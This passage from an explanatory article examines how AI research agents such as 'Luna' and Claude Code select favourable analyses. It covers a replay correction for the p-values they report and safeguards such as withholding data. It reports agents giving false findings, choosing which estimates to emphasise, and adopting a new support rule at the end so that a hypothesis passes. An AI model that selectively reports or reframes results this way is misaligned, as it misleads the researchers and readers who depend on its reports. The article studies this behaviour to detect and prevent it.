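After allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper bound was 0.052, so the finding narrowly missed significance.

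The correction was far more severe in the employment trial with no effects. Luna chose its original analysis again on 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. Replay reduced its rate of false findings from 98% to 5%. It also reduced the rate from 97% to 6% in datasets from three published economics studies in which the treatments were shuffled or invented.

The 5% figure required 640 fresh agent runs for each finding, so checking a single p-value would cost $640 at an assumed $1 a run. The restaurant study took 3,000 runs. Replay also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a planned test of employment detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while replay with 240 runs confirmed Luna's finding in 50%.

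Using fresh data is better than replay when fresh data are available. Luna's saved analyses found an effect in 68% of new datasets from the same simulation. When there was no real effect, they gave false positives only 4% to 6% of the time. Replay is most useful when new data are expensive or impossible to collect, as with data on restaurants in 1992.

The method also depends on several assumptions:

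- The people, restaurants or other units in the data are independent of one another. Time series and maps are outside its scope.
- The agent describes its analysis accurately and can tell whether two analyses are the same.
- It chooses the same analysis often enough to measure. A request to "find me something interesting" may scatter its choices too widely.
- Its preference for favourable results is about the same on small subsamples as on the full data.
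- The researcher wrote the instructions without regard to the data and did not change them after seeing results.

The assumption about sample size is hard to check, because a subsample can hide effects that would have drawn the agent's attention in the full data. More replays don't solve this. Gunsilius and colleagues also had to make the subsamples look natural, because agents in early trials noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two.

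The assumption about instructions leaves the biggest opening for gaming. A researcher could try ten versions of the instructions, keep the most impressive report and submit only the instructions that produced it for replay. The correction would then account for the agent's choice of analysis but not the researcher's choice of report.

### When the verdict moves more than the estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite in June. They gave two agents data that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, each did the task 20 times under ordinary instructions and 20 times with an added instruction to try defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

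With that push, Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. Yet the share of its estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to plans that lacked a rule for what would count as support. Under ordinary instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included one, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. With the push, only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis.

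But the same numbers imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis, so having a rule in the plan was not enough. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a registered rule, compared with ten before. One run adopted a new rule at the end, and the hypothesis passed it because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the right direction. A program or a separate agent that applied the registered rule would have prevented this.

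The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the agents' estimates, while Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one result each agent chose to report. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run under ordinary instructions, and roughly ten of them supported the hypothesis. With that many already available, an agent can change its conclusion by choosing which estimates to emphasise, and the average of all 53 will stay the same.

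They also agree that telling a recent agent what to believe has little effect. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and this did not detectably change the estimates or verdicts. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that gave agents pro- or anti-immigration personas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often produced significant results that matched its persona, but Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna never did.

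Asking for a certain kind of result is different. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna to find the most compelling result for a pro-immigration think tank, using data from the same surveys. Luna selected for strong evidence rather than for the client's politics. It tried six outcomes and led with the clearest one, which went against the think tank's position. Luna chose that analysis about 2.4 times as often as usual when its result looked favourable. The finding survived the correction, which raised its p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

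The older systems that Luo and colleagues tested selected results without being asked for an exciting finding, because their scoring step had access to the test data. They did not distort everything, however. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system reported only the more favorable of two measures, and Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list.

The same model can behave differently on different tasks. Sonnet 5.5 said it would not lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the restaurant data, and replay found no selection. But on the simulated trial, it reported a false finding 74% of the time. When Kirgis and colleagues asked agents for a conference paper, the agents gave up their strongest claims. A test of one agent on one task is therefore a poor guide to whether the next report can be trusted.

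### Honest labels and locked data

Many safeguards depend on somebody describing their own work truthfully. Spector says that preregistration relies on good faith. A time stamp shows when a researcher filed a plan, but not whether the data already existed. Exploratory sections, handwritten logs and the agents' own corrections have the same weakness. These safeguards still help honest people avoid fooling themselves, and they take little effort and work for any kind of research.

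Other safeguards control who can see the data. A third party can hold back half of a dataset, or a journal can ask for new data collected after registration. Software can seal the test scores until an agent has committed to its answer. DISCO, the method of Madras and colleagues, hides most of the evidence from the agent that picks hypotheses. These controls limit late registration and the repeated use of held-out data even when the researcher or agent wants to cheat. A third party that also counts every attempt limits the use of many plans too.

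Controlling access to data doesn't prevent trivial hypotheses or misleading abstracts, so referees still have to read the paper. It also restricts exploration, and it can't help with records that researchers have already read. Fields that depend on such records have to rely on researchers to label their analyses honestly until new data arrive.

AI agents are easier to keep away from test data than people are, because they can open only the files somebody gives them. But the laboratory that wants the result often chooses those files. If the same company trains the agent, holds the test data and publishes the findings, outsiders still have to rely on its good faith. Withholding the data is a much better safeguard when the data is held by someone who gains nothing from a positive result.
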